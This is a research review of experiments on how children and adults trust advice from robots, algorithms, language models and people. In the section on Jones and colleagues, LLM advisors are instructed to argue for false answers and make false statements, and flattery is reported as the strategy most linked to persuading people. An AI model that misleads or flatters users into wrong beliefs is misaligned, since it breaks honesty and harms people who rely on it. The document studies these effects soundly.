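In most of these experiments, an informant is either always right or always wrong, whereas real machines are more often right for a while and then wrong. Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tested this second pattern in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, using a guessing game that 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played online. Each player had one partner, either a Nao or a young woman, shown in recorded videos.

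On each of eight trials, an unfamiliar object appeared with three possible names. The partner suggested one, and the player then chose. A player who ignored the partner and guessed would pick the suggested name a third of the time. The suggestion was right on the first four trials and wrong on the last four. After each wrong suggestion, depending on the group, the partner said "oops I made a mistake", said the same and apologised, or pointed and said "ha ha I told you the wrong one".

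On the first trial, before they had seen how well the partner knew the names, about 61% of children followed the woman and 62% followed the robot. Among adults, about 82% followed the woman and 80% the robot. Both age groups therefore started with some trust in an unfamiliar robot, about as much as in a person, and that trust grew when the robot answered correctly.

Most children still trusted their partner after a single mistake. On the sixth trial, just after that mistake, between 57% and 68% followed their partner, depending on the group. On the seventh, after a second mistake, at most 43% did. Adults' trust also fell sharply after a second mistake, but from a higher level.

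Adults followed the partner 33 percentage points less often after seeing it make a mistake, and children aged 6 and 7 followed it 45 points less often. Children aged 4 and 5 did not differ significantly from either group. These figures combine people who played with the robot and people who played with the woman, although the study's title mentions only robots.

It is debatable whether the adults trusted their partner too much. Before the eighth trial, the partner had been right four times out of seven, which is better than guessing among three names. Someone who thought the mistakes were bad luck was right to keep following it. But all three mistakes came in a row, on trials five to seven, which suggested that something had changed. The game also rewarded players for rejecting the partner. On the last four trials it counted either of the other two names as correct, so a child who stopped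 following the partner was immediately told that the answer was correct.

The two age groups also played under different conditions. An experimenter guided the children through the game over a video call, while the adults played alone and may have paid less attention, despite the checks Flanagan and colleagues included.

Children cared why the partner had been wrong. On the seventh trial, they were less likely to follow a partner who had boasted of misleading them than one who had admitted a mistake. Only 7% of children followed the boastful woman, so they were avoiding her suggestions, not just ignoring them. Adults recognised the bad intention but were not significantly less likely to follow the boastful partner, possibly because the game had no serious stakes for them.

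Apologies seemed to help the robot with older children. Children aged 6 and 7 followed an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman, but they were less forgiving than younger children when a robot only admitted its mistake. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children expect people to apologise out of politeness, so a robot's apology may seem more sincere. The evidence for this is fairly thin, because each combination of partner and reaction had 28 children, only about half of them aged 6 or 7, and the researchers chose this analysis after their original plan. An apology is also no evidence that the robot's next answer will be right, so it may restore children's trust without making that trust better calibrated.

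### Whether children need to see a mind in the robot

Brink and Wellman also asked the 3-year-olds in their study whether the robots could think for themselves and choose to move. Children who said so more strongly were more likely to favour the accurate robot. This would make sense if children apply their rules for human teachers only to things that seem to have minds.

In their other experiment, 47 children heard the names from two faceless plastic machines that looked somewhat like sea urchins. No woman talked to them. A hand pulled a string to "activate" each machine's voice, the same robotic one as before. The children recognised which machine had been accurate but did not consistently trust it afterwards. Their choices did not depend on how much of a mind they saw in the machines.

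This is some evidence against the idea that children treat machines as instruments, since an accurate instrument should be worth following whatever it looks like. But the machines differed from the robots in more than their faces. The robots answered questions, whereas the machines played a recorded voice when someone pulled a string, as some toys do. A child could reasonably doubt that a recording would be right about the next object. The experiment can't separate the effects of seeming to have a mind, having a face, and seeming to respond to the surroundings.

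Later results do not consistently support the link with perceived mind. Flanagan and colleagues found that children trusted the robot more overall if they thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions, but not if they thought it could think or knew good from bad. Adults who saw more of a mind in the robot trusted it less, the opposite of what Brink and Wellman found. Geng and colleagues found that beliefs about agency helped explain how much children trusted voice assistants and humans, but they report no such effect for robots in their summary. The 5-year-olds tested by Goldman and colleagues accepted an accurate robot's answers even though it showed little agency.

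Mao instead measured how well children could reason about minds. In one story, Nao's book was in a backpack but Nao thought it was in a drawer, and the child had to say where Nao would look. When the robot had been accurate, children who did better on these stories trusted it slightly less, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.18 after Mao controlled for age. Mao's analysis counted each of a child's answers separately. That group had only 51 children, and correlations this small would not be significant if each child counted once, so the result is weak evidence that understanding minds makes children more cautious.

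### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) tested whether perceiving a mind causes trust by telling children what each robot could do. Asking children what they thought of a robot couldn't have shown this, because a child who already trusts a robot may credit it with more abilities. The three studies included 287 children aged 6 to 9 in the United States, who saw pictures of Nao robots that were identical except for colour.

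The researchers described four robots. One could understand things with its "mind", meaning it could figure things out, remember, make choices and talk to others. Another could feel things in its "heart", such as happiness, sadness and love, and knew what was nice and what was mean. A third had a "body" and could feel hungry, tired, sick or in pain. The fourth could do none of these things.

In the second rating study, the researchers also told the 96 children what each robot could not do and checked that they understood. The children then rated each robot from 0 to 3. The table shows the averages.

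| Description | How much the child wants to learn from it | How smart it is | How nice it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 2.02 | 2.28 | 1.94 |
| Heart | 1.62 | 1.51 | 2.45 |
| Body | 1.51 | 1.34 | 2.02 |
| None of these | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.56 |

The children thought the robot with a heart was nicest but would rather learn from the one with a mind. These distinctions became clearer with age, mostly between 7 and 8. Having any of the three kinds of capacity made children more willing to learn from a robot, even when the capacity seemed irrelevant to teaching. For example, they were more willing to learn from a robot that gets hungry than from one that doesn't.

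Another 96 children then had to choose which robot to rely on, not just rate them. Half answered factual questions, in which two robots gave different names for an unfamiliar object. The other half answered social questions. The researchers told them that two robots had given different numbers of stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none, without saying how many, and asked which robot's example they would follow. Each child made nine choices, three for each pair of robots.

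On factual questions, children from about the age of seven and a half preferred the robot with a mind to the one with a heart. Their estimated chance of choosing it was at least 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. On social questions, children had no reliable preference between the two at any age. Children aged eight and a half and older preferred the robot with a mind to the one with a body on both kinds of question. When choosing between the robot with a heart and the one with a body, they chose each about equally often.

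Children's choices changed between factual and social questions, which suggests that they match a robot's abilities to the question instead of trusting whichever robot seems most like a person. They had rated the robots with a mind, a heart and a body as about equally similar to themselves. But they did not favour the robot with a heart on social questions, although one might have expected them to because it was nice.

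The social result calls for caution. The children did not know what either robot had given, so they could not judge whether its example was generous. The question measured imitation and had no correct answer, so the lack of a preference may mean only that the children had no basis for choosing between the robots. The researchers also reused their earlier descriptions, which did not say what each robot lacked, and did not check whether the children had understood them. Some children may have assumed that a robot that knew right from wrong could also remember things.

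Even the factual result doesn't isolate the effect of perceived agency, because the robot with a mind could remember things and talk to others as well as make choices. Memory and conversation would help it learn what objects are called, so children may have chosen it because it seemed more competent. This would fit Flanagan and colleagues' finding that children's trust in a robot was associated with what they thought it knew. A study could separate agency from competence by comparing a robot that could make choices but had no memory with one that had a memory but made no choices.

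None of the robots had a track record either, so the experiment can't show whether describing a robot as having a mind would still matter once children had seen it make mistakes. It also can't show whether children would follow an accurate robot described as having no mind over an inaccurate one described as having a mind.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

Age is the best-supported explanation for the differences between studies, because several of them compared younger and older children on the same task. Older preschoolers rely more on accuracy and less on whether the informant is human. Li and Yow found this with mistaken informants, and Goldman and colleagues with robots that gestured. By about 7 or 8, children also distinguish between kinds of ability.

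Age does not consistently affect whether children prefer robots or humans in general. Dolan reports that older children in the study by Stower and colleagues favoured the human more than younger children did. Mao summarises an earlier study, *Shall I Trust You?*, in which 3-year-olds trusted a human more and 7-year-olds trusted a robot more. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the shift towards the human in the study by Stower and colleagues was strongest when the human was the reliable one, so some of it may reflect older children's greater attention to accuracy.

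Researchers have also tested whether the kind of question affects whom children believe. Mao varied the subject of the question, and Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi varied whether it was factual or social. Both affected children's choices, though in Mao's experiment the subject mostly affected how strongly children relied on accuracy. Earlier work that Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi review found that children prefer technology for plain facts and for questions about machines, but not for personal, emotional or moral questions. A study that uses only object names may therefore make children seem more willing to believe robots than they would be on other subjects.

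None of these studies tested the same robot both on video and in the room. Children followed the accurate robot both in Winnipeg, where the robots were live, and in Brink and Wellman's experiment, where they were on video, so a robot need not be present for children to consider its record. But presence could still affect how children choose between a robot and a person. A live robot may be more appealing, or more distracting, as Geiskkovitch and colleagues suspected when their harder task failed.

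Children in Stower and colleagues' study may plausibly have leaned towards the robot because it was new to them, since an unfamiliar talking robot is more interesting than another adult. Novelty could equally explain why younger children give up sooner on a robot that makes mistakes, because they have little other experience of it. Testing either idea would take repeated sessions with the same robot. The children in Flanagan and colleagues' study played for only about ten minutes.

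The effect of culture is also untested, because no study here ran the same procedure in two countries. In the Chinese and Singaporean experiments, young preschoolers forgave a person's mistakes more readily than a robot's, whereas Flanagan and colleagues found no overall difference between the two in American children. But many of the American children were older, had just seen the partner get four names right, and learned after each trial whether following it had worked. Any of these could explain the different result without culture.

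## Experiments in which adults take advice from people and machines

A child who hears two names for an unfamiliar object can only pick one. Adults who get advice often have an estimate already, and they can move any distance from it. The weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, then changes the estimate to 130 after an advisor says 160. The estimate has moved 30 of the 60 sweets towards the advice, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it completely.

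The weight also suggests how good people think the advice is. If they average the two numbers according to how precise they think each is, a weight of w means they treat the advice as w ÷ (1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate (*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 2026). At a weight of 0.5 they treat the two as equally precise, and at 0.3 they treat the advice as less than half as precise. People usually move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, as Logg, Minson and Moore note in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), although going halfway would generally make them more accurate.

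The average weight people give to advice can hide differences in how they respond. If five people ignore the advice and five adopt it fully, the average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had moved halfway. Himmelstein (2022) found that responses cluster at no change, at full adoption and at a point in between. In Himmelstein's model, people first decide quickly whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise then work out how far to move. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the average weight was 0.51 among people who changed their portfolio, but 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports the share of people who changed their answer separately from how far those people moved.

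The ratio can also become extreme when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advisor had said 102 and the person had moved to 104, the weight would be 2. Logg and colleagues count anything above 1 as 1 and anything below 0 as 0, so a person who moves away from the advice gets the same weight, 0, as one who ignores it.

Advice can also affect people without changing their estimates. Someone who guessed 100 and hears 101 may stick with 100 and feel surer of it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that the closer the advice was to people's initial estimates, the more it raised their confidence, even when its weight was zero. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore measures how advice changes both people's best guess and the probabilities they give to all the possible answers.

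### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two papers from the 2010s are often cited for opposite conclusions about advice from machines. In the earlier one, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people used application data to predict how well business students had done, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the true results, some saw this for their own forecasts, some for both and some for neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

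People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the first study, seeing the model's errors lowered average confidence in it from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

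Some of this lost confidence was a sensible correction. In another study, the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers. People who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. Those who had seen its results expected 15, which was still too many. Giving up on the model was a mistake when the alternative was worse. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% bet on it after seeing it err, compared with 63% of those who had not.

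Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. All received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below his actual weight. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they thought it was other people's average estimate. The gap was similar for forecasts of song rankings (0.37 and 0.21) and of how much one person would like another on a date (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

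The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues, main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew about accuracy | Some had seen the model's errors | Nothing |
| Alternative to the algorithm | Usually their own forecast | Advice from other people |
| Possible responses | Choose one or the other | Move any distance towards the advice |

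Seeing the model make errors accounts for most of the aversion in the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. The alternative to the algorithm also matters. When Logg and colleagues ran the airline task without showing any results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Comparison with oneself therefore weakens the preference for the algorithm without reversing it. Aversion can also occur without that comparison, since Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect of seeing errors when the alternative was another participant.

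The two results are therefore compatible. People start with a fairly high opinion of an algorithm and lower it when they see mistakes, sometimes by more than the mistakes justify. People who show "appreciation" can still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that the advice came from one person chosen out of 314, and others that an algorithm had based it on all 314 people's estimates. The best weight to give the advice would have been about 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm. People gave it 0.24 and 0.34, so they fell much further short with the algorithm.

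Seventy national security professionals with experience in forecasting gave little weight to advice from either source, and with the algorithm's advice they were less accurate than members of the public.

### Reputations and stated likelihoods

In both papers, people heard little about how good the advisor was before they used it. Allan, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI*, tested whether such information makes people rely on an AI neither too much nor too little. In three experiments with 296 people in total, participants looked at pictures of household scenes for either 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered questions about details, such as whether the kettle was black or grey. On most questions, they saw a partner's answer before giving their own. Half thought the partner was an image-reading AI, and the rest thought it was a person.

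The researchers measured influence by how much more often people answered correctly after a correct suggestion than after a wrong one. In the first experiment, they described the partner as right six times out of ten in one part of the session and eight times out of ten in the other. People followed the partner more when it was described as more accurate, and this effect was about the same for the AI and the human.

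In the second experiment, each suggestion had a near 100%, about 75% or about 50% chance of being right. People followed suggestions at the two higher levels more than those at the lowest. When they had seen a picture only briefly, they relied more on the near-certain suggestions but not significantly more on the others. This is roughly what they should do if their memory is worse after a brief look and they want to follow whichever is more accurate, their memory or the suggestion.

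But in both experiments the partner was right exactly half the time, whatever the researchers had said, so its suggestions were worthless and people had adjusted their reliance to a mere claim about accuracy. The stated likelihoods were true only in the third experiment. There, people with a weaker memory of the scene relied more on both the 75% suggestions and the near-certain ones. Allan and colleagues see this as an improvement due to honest likelihoods, though they did not directly test the difference between the experiments.

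They also conclude that similar mental mechanisms regulate how far people follow an AI and a person. The results fit this, but each group had only about 50 people, so the experiments could have missed modest differences. In the first experiment, people initially rated the AI's memory higher relative to their own than they rated the human partner's, although the two were equally useless and people followed them about equally.

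### Advisors that are always right or always wrong

Many people now get advice from chatbots, which can argue for their answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how much to rely on such advisors. The advisors were large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether a real billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the LLM advisor which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements.

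In the first four conversations, the advisor built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth and last, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the advisor's answer.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
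|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: LLM, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: LLM, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: LLM, participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: LLM, participant confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: bare hint, participant confident and correct | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint, participant confident and correct | No | 19% | – | 16% |
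| 4: LLM, participant confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human advisor, participant confident | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 1 involved 123 psychology students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. They relied more on the advisor that had always been right than on the one that had always been wrong, so they had learned something from the feedback.

The students still had not learned enough. Like the robot that nearly always turns to the wrong box, this advisor was informative, because its record gave students a reason to keep their own answer when it disagreed with them. Yet 61% of them switched on the final question. They had been very unsure about that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that around 40% would have switched by chance, but 61% is significantly more.

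The students rated their likelihood of following this advisor's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, which is another case where ratings did not match reliance. They also couldn't tell why the advisor was wrong, and thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Sperber and colleagues would call the first a failure of competence and the second a failure of benevolence. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a user who mistakes deception for honest error may go on trusting the system about other things.

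### Why people could not tell without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. About nine in ten switched to the advisor's answer, regardless of whether the advisor had been right every time, half the time or never.

Jones and colleagues had expected some learning even without feedback, and earlier work supported this. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), accurate advisors influenced people more than inaccurate ones did, and the pattern was similar with and without feedback. People can learn without feedback by noticing whether an advisor agrees with answers they are sure of, as long as those answers are mostly right.

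In the new experiments, the researchers picked the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. Every advisor agreed with the student on two questions and disagreed on two, so a student could tell an advisor that was always right from one that was always wrong only by the quality of their arguments. The result is therefore good evidence that people can't reliably judge an LLM by how it argues, but weaker evidence that they would fail to notice a bad advisor on subjects they know well.

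The students seem to have had some sense of when the advisor was wrong. Across the first two experiments, in the first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, it won 84% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. After Experiment 2, students also said that the advisor that was always right had made fewer mistakes than the others. But this did not affect what they did on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

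Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, so differences between the students who took part in the first two experiments could not explain its results. Persuasion was also harder than before, because the final question was the one each student had been most confidently right about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67% of students followed an advisor that had previously always been right, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the advisor that had been right and 48% followed the one that had been wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

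The 67% had just seen the advisor get four questions right, including two on which they had been confidently wrong. Following the more accurate source was a reasonable policy, though it failed on the question the researchers had chosen. The 48% who followed the bad advisor without feedback had no such evidence that it was reliable, but they also had no way to check it.

The adults who adjusted to iCub's accuracy and the preschoolers who preferred an accurate robot could check the robot's answers against feedback or what they already knew, so neither result shows that people would learn to discount a robot when they have no way to check its answers.

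### A conversation or a bare hint

Half the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" that gave an answer without reasons. Across all conditions, 17% followed this message on the final question, while 42% switched after a conversation.

A source's track record also affected whether people followed its hints. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may simply have learned how often the source's answer was correct, as they would with an instrument, and that conversation added a separate persuasive effect. They found no significant evidence that talking to the advisor made people give its record more weight.

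Whether a good record matters more in conversation than with hints depends partly on the measure. The difference looks large in percentage points, as a good record raised the share of people who switched by 46 points in conversation and 19 with hints. It looks smaller in the main analysis, which used odds. A good record multiplied the odds of switching by roughly eight in conversation and five with hints. The record also had a larger effect on the change in people's confidence in conversation, but this difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The experiment leaves open whether conversation builds a kind of trust that a bare answer cannot.

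The two groups also heard different descriptions of the source of the advice. The instructions for the hints mentioned "an experimental AI assistant", while those for the conversations mentioned only "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have put some people off.

The hint is probably the closer comparison for robots, because a robot that turns its head towards a box, or says only "the left one", gives no reasons. If the same holds for robots, people who are sure of their own answer will seldom change it because of a head turn, though they will still be more willing to if the robot has a good record.

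### Language models and human advisors

Experiment 4 compared an LLM with human advisors. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online and had 123 of them advise others. Everyone who took advice received feedback, and the advisor had been right either always or half the time. Across all five questions, people's final answers matched the LLM's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time.

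These figures include questions on which the advisor and the person agreed from the start. The LLM's advantage was larger when the two disagreed in the first conversation, with 83% adopting its answer compared with 50% adopting a human's. The advisor had no track record at that point, so a track record can't explain this advantage.

A preference for machines doesn't easily explain this either. The researchers called both kinds of advisor "an advisor". Of the people who had talked to the LLM, 94% realised it was an AI, but about half of those who had talked to a human also thought their advisor was an AI. The people who had talked to a human were about equally likely to follow their advisor whether they believed it was a human or an AI.

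The content of the messages is a likelier explanation. The LLM's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time the researchers told them to argue against their own first answer. Even when they were defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM. One claimed that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. The experiment shows that an LLM can out-argue a random stranger on science questions, but it provides little evidence about how an LLM would compare with a physics teacher.

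A good record also helped the LLM more than the human advisors. On the final question, 90% of people followed an LLM that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant. People may expect a machine to keep performing as it has, but may attribute a person's correct answers to luck. Jones and colleagues also suggest that poor explanations cancelled out the humans' good records. This fits with the finding that people recognised that the consistently correct humans had made few mistakes but didn't rate them as more reliable.

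A good record did not clearly raise reliance on the LLM above its starting point. People whose advisor had always been right went with the LLM's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% in the last, which was not a significant rise. This comparison was slightly biased against finding a rise, because more of the LLM's first answers were true. In an unplanned analysis that allowed for this, the rise was from 74% to 90% and just significant. On the whole, people trusted the LLM from the start and mainly used feedback to trust it less. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern with a much simpler machine.

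### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

The researchers found that true answers were only somewhat easier to defend than false ones. If the advantage were much larger, people could rely on good arguments and worry less about track records. In Experiment 4, human advisors won 65% of final disagreements when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For the LLM, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that fell just short of significance.

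Across the four experiments combined, the LLM persuaded people more when it argued for a true answer than for a false one, but the size of this advantage depended on how confident they were in their first answer. It was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of the advantage came from people who were confident in a correct answer and kept it. People who knew little about a question were about as easy to move towards a false answer as a true one, and they are the people most likely to ask for advice.

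The advantage appeared only in conversation. Bare hints were no more convincing when they were true, so people were not just recognising the right answer when they saw it. Arguing for a false answer can expose its weaknesses. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9. When the LLM had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, it conceded in 8% of conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of 1,467 in which it had to defend the truth.

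Models' concessions once made it easier for people to resist false answers, but newer models may concede less often. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while the fourth used GPT-5, which never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had also removed some of the hardest positions to defend, so the change of model only partly explains the lack of concessions.

### Flattery and effortful thinking

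Jones and colleagues used another LLM to label what happened in the 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against those of human readers. Of the strategies they looked for, flattery had the most consistent link with success. When the LLM flattered the person in its first message, the odds that the person would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for features of the person's opening message, such as its length and whether it disagreed.

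This is a correlation, and the LLM may have flattered people who already sounded ready to agree, in ways the analysis missed. Flattery wasn't necessary, because GPT-5 persuaded most people while using it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Misleading statements were also correlated with success, while appeals to authority were correlated with failure, perhaps because the LLM made them when it was already failing to persuade.

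People also differed in how easily they changed their minds. In the first three experiments, students filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. The part that best predicted resistance was "need for cognition", or how much a person likes to think hard. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt the advisor's answer. Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate first answers, but they were no better at resisting the LLM's advice.

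### Students and hard questions

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The effect of feedback does not seem to be limited to students, because the older adults in Experiment 4 also followed an LLM with a good record more than one with a mixed record. But everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without it comes only from the student experiments.

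The questions limit the conclusions more, because the researchers chose ones that people find hard and often get wrong. When participants said they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. On questions like these, deferring to an advisor does little harm to accuracy on average, and people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. A person asking about their own job or home town would be much better able to notice that an advisor was wrong.

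We therefore can't use the percentages in the table to estimate how often people follow chatbots in daily life. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. Students with and without feedback in Experiment 3 faced the same kinds of questions and arguments, so the effect of feedback is the best-supported result.

The advisors were also unusual. An LLM instructed to defend a false answer may argue differently from one that makes an ordinary mistake, and few people would keep using a system that was wrong every time. Five short conversations in one sitting also show little about months of use, when people may discover some errors long after the advice. Jones and colleagues did not pay anyone for being right, and people might check more carefully when a wrong answer has consequences for them.

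## Experiments that change only what people are told about the source

The language model in the last experiment by Jones and colleagues argued better than the human advisors, so its success shows little about whether people think better of machines than of other people. To test this, researchers can keep the words or behaviour the same and change only what they tell participants about the source. Any difference in people's responses must then come from their beliefs about the source. Hovland and Weiss used this method with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, and Wiese and colleagues used it with photographs of a robot's eyes.

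This method doesn't reveal which belief about the source affected people's responses. The label "AI" may suggest that the source has read a great deal, that it has no feelings, or that nobody will answer for its mistakes. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* attributed the same computer-security advice to an AI or a human. It leaves open whether participants responded to the label or to assumptions about quality, transparency or accountability. People can also misread a label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a line under each text stated that ChatGPT had written it, but some readers may have distinguished between ChatGPT as the writer and the sources it had used.

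A label can also reveal the purpose of the study. Someone who rates a robot and then a person doing the same task will probably guess that the researchers want to compare them, and may exaggerate the difference or hide it. Giving each participant only one label makes such guesses less likely, but requires more participants.

### How sure a machine seems

People tend to be more confident when they are right, so a colleague's quick answer is usually better evidence than a hesitant one. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested whether people also judge how confident a machine is. Its seven experiments were preregistered between December 2022 and September 2024.

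In the first, 113 people decided which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers adjusted the pattern until each person was right about two-thirds of the time. Participants then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and after each choice used a slider to rate from 0 to 100 how confident the person or robot had been. In fact, a computer generated both sets of choices and response times from the same data on earlier human participants.

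Participants thought the agents were more confident when they answered quickly. They also rated the agents' confidence at an average of 55 for correct choices and 45 for wrong ones. Nobody told them which choices were correct, but they could look for the pattern themselves. When the pattern was easier to see, they rated the agents as more confident in correct choices and slightly less confident in wrong ones. People's confidence in their own choices tends to change in the same way.

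Speed affected these judgements slightly more for the robot than for the person. Judging a robot by its speed is doubtful outside this experiment, because a person hesitates when unsure, but a program may take the same time whether or not the evidence is clear. Participants seem to have applied a rule about people to a machine, as Reeves and Nass would predict.

However, participants thought the robot was more confident than the other agent, and this difference recurred in most of the later experiments.

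| Task | Description of the machine | Person's apparent confidence | Machine's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern | Robot | 45.7 | 54.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern, with fast and even response times | Robot | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Finding a faint pattern, with fast and even response times | Computer algorithm | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | Computer algorithm | 59.1 | 63.2 |
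| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 70.3 | 69.9 |

In the second experiment, both agents behaved like a neural network that the researchers had trained on the task, and always answered in about a quarter of a second. This speed may have widened the gap, since a person who answers that fast every time may seem to be guessing. But the gap also appeared in the first experiment, which used human response times. In the third experiment, Colombatto and Fleming removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a computer algorithm. The gap was still about 9 points, so it did not depend on the machine having a humanlike body.

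The gap was largest when people began watching an agent and shrank as they saw more of its choices, especially among those who had watched the person first. They apparently expected the machine to be surer, then partly corrected this when it behaved no differently. But everyone rated both agents, so some may have rated the machine higher because they had guessed what the study was about.

Participants may also have used "confident" to mean a feeling of certainty when rating the person, but the probability of a correct answer when rating the algorithm. If so, a higher rating for the algorithm doesn't necessarily mean that they thought it had more of a mind.

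### Emotions and expectations of accuracy

The gap disappeared when the agents named the emotions on photographed faces. The 60 people in this experiment also did not rate the agents significantly differently on competence or trustworthiness, whereas those who watched the pattern and population tasks had rated the machine higher on both.

Colombatto and Fleming found that order mattered here too. People who saw the algorithm first rated the person as more confident (73 to 69), while people who saw the person first rated the algorithm as more confident (71 to 67). The researchers suggest that watching a person make surprising choices raised participants' opinion of the algorithm. A simpler explanation is that ratings rose over time in this experiment, which could have favoured whichever agent came second.

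The machine's advantage was largest for spotting patterns, smaller for populations, and absent for emotions. This is roughly the order in which one would expect people to credit machines with expertise. But different groups did each task, and the researchers registered the emotion experiment about a year after the others, during which time many people first used chatbots.

The seventh experiment tested the effect of expected accuracy directly. Fifty-seven people watched two algorithms look for the pattern and learned after each choice whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants no longer received feedback. They rated the previously better algorithm's confidence at 58.9 and the other's at 55.1.

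Both agents were algorithms, so perceived humanness can't explain this result. Expected accuracy alone changed how confident a source seemed. But a 25-point difference in past accuracy changed perceived confidence by less than 4 points, while calling an agent a machine instead of a person changed it by 9 to 12 points in the same task. Either people assume that machines are far better at spotting patterns, or the label affects something besides expected accuracy. Colombatto and Fleming think that people may also generally tend to see AI as confident.

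### From apparent confidence to advice

People may give too much weight to a source's answers if they overestimate how certain the source is. In the fifth experiment, 52 people looked for the pattern, saw the choice of another participant or an algorithm, and could then change their own choice. The two advisors were equally accurate. When the advice conflicted with their first choice, people changed their minds more often if they thought it came from the algorithm.

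It is unclear how much more often people switched when they disagreed with the algorithm than when they disagreed with the person. Colombatto and Fleming report that people switched in 30% of disagreements overall, but the averages from their statistical model, if they are on the usual log-odds scale, imply about 87% for the algorithm and 61% for the person. Participants also did not rate the advisors' confidence, so this experiment can't show that apparent confidence persuaded them.

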